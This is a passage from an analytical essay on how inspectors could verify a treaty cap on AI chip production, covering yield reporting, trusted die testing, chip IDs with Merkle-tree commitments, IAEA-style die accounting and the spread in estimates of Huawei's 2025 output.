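| 22% | 32,000 | 4,500 | 120 |
| 21% | 16,000 | 17,600 | 240 |

The advantage is greatest when a state understates its yield only slightly. To catch an understatement of one percentage point, inspectors who sample every kind of die would have to test more dies in a month than the state is hiding.

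The last column assumes that a die correctly reported as failing will always fail again. In practice, a borderline die may fail one test and pass the next. If 2 percent of correctly reported failures passed a retest, inspectors would need to sample slightly more than 50 dies to catch the largest lie in the table, and should raise the alarm only if at least four passed.

State B must also be unable to change the map after it learns which dies the inspectors want. The IAEA faces a similar problem with deliveries of nuclear material. Under the solution Baker describes, a plant declares certain materials when they arrive and holds them for a set time, during which inspectors may visit at short notice. A fab could similarly file each wafer map on the day of the test and hold the wafer for a week before sawing it. That would add a week to a process that already takes months.

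### A test that both sides trust

Inspectors could test 24 dies, or even 200, in a day or two, but finding a test whose result both states would accept is much harder.

If inspectors only watched State B run its own program on its own machine, they wouldn't know whether the program was written to fail certain good dies. They might find out by reading the program, but that would also reveal Huawei's limits. Inspectors could instead mix in dies that they know to be good, without telling the operator which ones. According to Baker, nuclear inspectors check their equipment with calibration materials in much the same way. A program that failed the known good dies would be faulty or rigged. But a rigged program could still pass this check if it read the ID on each die and failed only the ones on a secret list.

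An independent test machine wouldn't solve the problem either. *Quantifiable Assurance* (2022) describes circuits that unlock a chip only after it completes a secure exchange, which are meant to stop a factory from making and selling extra chips without the designer's permission. Under a treaty, Huawei could use the same technique to make good dies appear dead until it sent them a code. Inspectors would have to study the chip's design to rule this out.

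Inspectors could also cut a failed die open and look for the defect. This would be slow, though possible for a couple of dozen dies a month. But the inspectors would see the layout of the circuits, and a die that failed because it was too slow might have no visible defect.

The dispute matters less if State B has to destroy every die it calls a failure. State B then gains nothing by failing a good die, and State A no longer needs to know whether the test was fair. Inspectors would instead have to track each failed die until it is destroyed, which requires a way to tell dies apart.

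### Chip IDs and published commitments

Many chips already carry an electronic chip ID, which *Quantifiable Assurance* describes as a unique number that can tag a chip throughout the supply chain. nacicankaya explains that the ID typically encodes the wafer lot, the wafer number and the die's position on the wafer. The test machine writes it at wafer sort, using the same kind of fuses that disable bad cores. Inspectors can read it through a few test pins on the circuit board without opening the package.

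Someone could later corrupt the number by blowing more fuses, but changing it to a chosen value would require opening the package and rebuilding the circuit with a focused beam of ions. Laboratories can look for signs that someone has repackaged a die, such as damaged surfaces or traces of acid.

nacicankaya proposes that TSMC publish a cryptographic commitment to its record of these IDs. TSMC would hash each entry, then hash the results in pairs, and continue until a single code remained. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the last code is its root. TSMC would publish a new root whenever it added a batch of chips and keep the entries themselves private. Web browsers already rely on the same method to check the certificates that identify websites.

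The root would let TSMC prove that a particular chip was in its record without revealing the others. TSMC would disclose only that chip's entry and one hash from each level of the tree, which is 21 hashes for a record of 1.6 million dies. Changing any entry afterwards would change the root, so a corrupt employee couldn't secretly delete the entries for chips that smugglers had diverted. Insiders are a plausible risk. In August 2025, Taiwanese authorities detained three current and former TSMC employees on suspicion of stealing secrets of its 2nm process.

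Like a hash of a fab's daily log, though, the root can't prove that the original record was complete. nacicankaya acknowledges this but considers a false original record a somewhat contrived threat, because someone would have had to make secret chips before governments had much reason to want them. The proposal also depends on neither the United States nor China controlling TSMC. nacicankaya only infers that TSMC has such a record, though it would be surprising if it didn't.

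SMIC could publish the same kind of root, but the threat would no longer be contrived, because a cap would give China a reason to leave dies out of the record from the first day, and SMIC is a Chinese company. The root would still stop SMIC from rewriting old entries to match whatever inspectors later found.

The record would be more useful if it had to list every site on every wafer, with its bin, and not only the dies that passed. Inspectors who had counted 20,000 finished wafers with 80 sites each would expect exactly 1.6 million entries. SMIC could still mislabel a good die, but it couldn't omit one without also hiding the wafer.

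Chips already in use provide another check. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors catalogue chip IDs and compare them with declared inventories. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an agreement that starts with unique IDs and a registry, then adds a chain of custody and random audits. If 1 percent of the chips in State B's data centres were missing from SMIC's record, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95 percent of the time.

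State B could try to defeat this by giving a hidden die the ID of a registered one. The fuses are hard to alter later, but State B controls the test machine that sets the ID. Inspectors would find the copy only if they came across both chips or discovered that one was supposed to be somewhere else. *Quantifiable Assurance* describes a stronger safeguard, a circuit that derives a fingerprint from random variations in the silicon. If inspectors recorded each die's fingerprint at wafer sort, the hidden die's fingerprint wouldn't match the one recorded for its copied ID.

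### A balance for every die site

Chip IDs would allow inspectors to demand an account of every die. On each finished wafer, State B would have to declare whether each die had gone to packaging, remained in storage or met its end in a crusher. One month's declaration might look like this:

| What happened to the die | Dies |
|---|---|
| Passed, sent to packaging | 250,000 |
| Passed, stored in the die bank | 69,000 |
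| Passed, then damaged in sawing and destroyed | 1,000 |
| Failed, kept for engineers to study | 10,000 |
| Failed, destroyed | 1,270,000 |
| Total die sites on 20,000 wafers | 1,600,000 |

Even in a small project, a test record alone may not account for every wafer. *The D0 Silicon Microstrip Tracker* (2010) reports that 206 wafers of a detector chip were made, with 148 usable dies on each. The project tested 120 wafers in early 1997 and 35 more in spring 2000, leaving 51 untested wafers with 7,548 dies. Two wafers broke during sawing. Workers also checked the separated dies by eye for scratches and missing corners. Under a treaty, the owner would have to say where the untested wafers were and prove that the broken ones had broken.

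Nuclear inspectors have used this kind of accounting for decades. They divide a plant into areas and calculate the material unaccounted for (MUF) in each one. The IAEA gives the formula as

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the stock at the beginning of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the stock physically counted at the end. Suppose State B's die bank began the month with 50,000 dies. Another 320,000 passed test, 250,000 went to packaging, and sawing ruined 1,000, so the bank should hold 119,000. If inspectors count 118,400, MUF is 600.

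A discrepancy is more alarming when the material comes as separate items than when it comes in bulk. In an area that holds only items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the IAEA expects MUF to be zero and investigates any other result. In a plant that handles powders and liquids, some discrepancy is normal because no measurement is perfect and some material gets stuck in the equipment. The expected uncertainty is 0.2 percent of the material at a uranium enrichment plant and 1 percent at a plutonium reprocessing plant.

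Those percentages can conceal a lot of material. If a plant separated 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, 1 percent would be 80 kg. The IAEA estimates that a weapon needs 8 kg, a figure critics consider too high, according to Baker.

Dies are discrete items, so chip inspectors would have an easier task in this respect. State B couldn't blame 600 missing dies on imprecise scales. But counting dies doesn't show whether they are labeled correctly. If State B recorded 160,000 good dies as destroyed failures and kept them, its declaration would still add up to 1.6 million.

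The IAEA calls entries that invite this trick "MUF tuners". They include discarded material that inspectors haven't verified, because a plant can adjust the amount to make its accounts balance. The 1,270,000 destroyed failures are by far the largest such entry in State B's declaration, so inspectors would have to watch the destruction. For AI chips in general, Baker suggests that inspectors attend the destruction or leave surveillance equipment to record it.

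Normal packaging practice makes the passing dies easy to count. Before sawing, the packager sticks the wafer to tape. A machine then picks off the good dies and leaves the rejects in place. A wafer with a 20 percent yield would have 16 gaps, and one with a 30 percent yield would have 24. A camera could count the gaps just before the crusher destroyed what was left. State B could cheat only by replacing the missing dies with fakes or by diverting the whole wafer before it reached the camera.

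Under this arrangement, every die that leaves the tape counts toward the cap and all the others are crushed. Inspectors wouldn't need to see a test program or run a test, but they would still need to examine some of the dies on the tape for fakes, which is easier than finding out whether real ones work. They could also delay the crushing until the plant's declarations had been checked. The IAEA describes monitoring systems that compare a plant's declarations with sensor data before the plant takes an irreversible step, such as welding a canister of spent fuel shut.

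State B's main objection would probably be about secrecy. The IAEA lets a state ask for a special accounting area around a commercially sensitive step, so that inspectors measure what goes in and out. That would protect the test program but not the yield, which inspectors could calculate by dividing the good dies coming out by the die sites going in. Huawei and SMIC would have to disclose their yields, which they have never published, to at least some inspectors.

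The balance also covers only the wafers on the list. If State B ran 1,000 undeclared wafers through another building, the 80,000 dies on them would not appear in any row, and the accounts would still balance. Inspectors who want to confirm good die area therefore have to count wafers as well.

### Estimates without inspectors

Some people think a basic agreement on AI chips could do without most of this. They expect that intelligence agencies could estimate a rival's total stock of chips to within about 5 percent. One reason is that they don't expect states to start hiding chips until late, so ordinary business records would exist for most chips.

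Skeptics reply that SemiAnalysis's and Bloomberg's estimates of Huawei's 2025 production differ by 50 percent. They doubt that intelligence agencies will do better than independent researchers in the next few years. Scher and Thiergart also say that public estimates of the number of AI chips are often very uncertain. Better records might help, but China and the United States could each reasonably distrust records written by the other's chipmakers.

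Other figures for 2025 are even further apart. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most* reports that a US official, Kessler, told Congress that Huawei could produce at most 200,000 Ascends that year. Mizuho expected Huawei to sell more than 700,000, according to Wccftech, and SemiAnalysis forecast shipments of 805,000. The Council on Foreign Relations overlooked both forecasts when it called 800,000 double the highest public estimate. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) put China's output of AI chips at 1 to 4 percent of American production.

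Part of the disagreement comes from counting different things. Kessler was describing production capacity, while SemiAnalysis counted shipments, which included chips with dies from TSMC. The Decoder reports SemiAnalysis's estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, so Kessler's figure would imply a steep fall if it covered the same chips. Forecasts also depend on assumptions that outsiders can't check. Patel and colleagues say they used conservative figures for SMIC's yield and its rate of improvement.

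Estimating the number of good dies China makes to within 5 percent seems optimistic. That number is the product of the wafers started, the share of them that carry AI dies, and the yield. If the errors in these three figures are independent, each has to be within about 3 percent for the product to be within 5 percent. For a yield of 20 percent, that means knowing the true figure lies between 19.4 and 20.6 percent. The yield estimates from CSIS and the Financial Times in early 2025 were 20 percentage points apart.

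Intelligence agencies may have sources inside SMIC or Huawei that researchers lack. An agency with a copy of the wafer maps could estimate the number of passing dies with an error well below 5 percent. But it couldn't easily show its evidence to other countries without exposing the source, and State B could dismiss the accusation as invented.

The accuracy the parties need depends on the agreement. Suppose each side must destroy 90 percent of its chips, and one side has a million. It should end up with 100,000, but if it hides 5 percent of its original stock, it keeps 150,000, which is 50 percent more than the agreement allows. The same error matters less under a production cap. If State B may make 320,000 good dies a month, an error of 5 percent would let it make 16,000 more without detection. An error of 50 percent would let it make 160,000 more, which is as many as it could hide by declaring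 a yield of 20 percent when the true yield was 30 percent.
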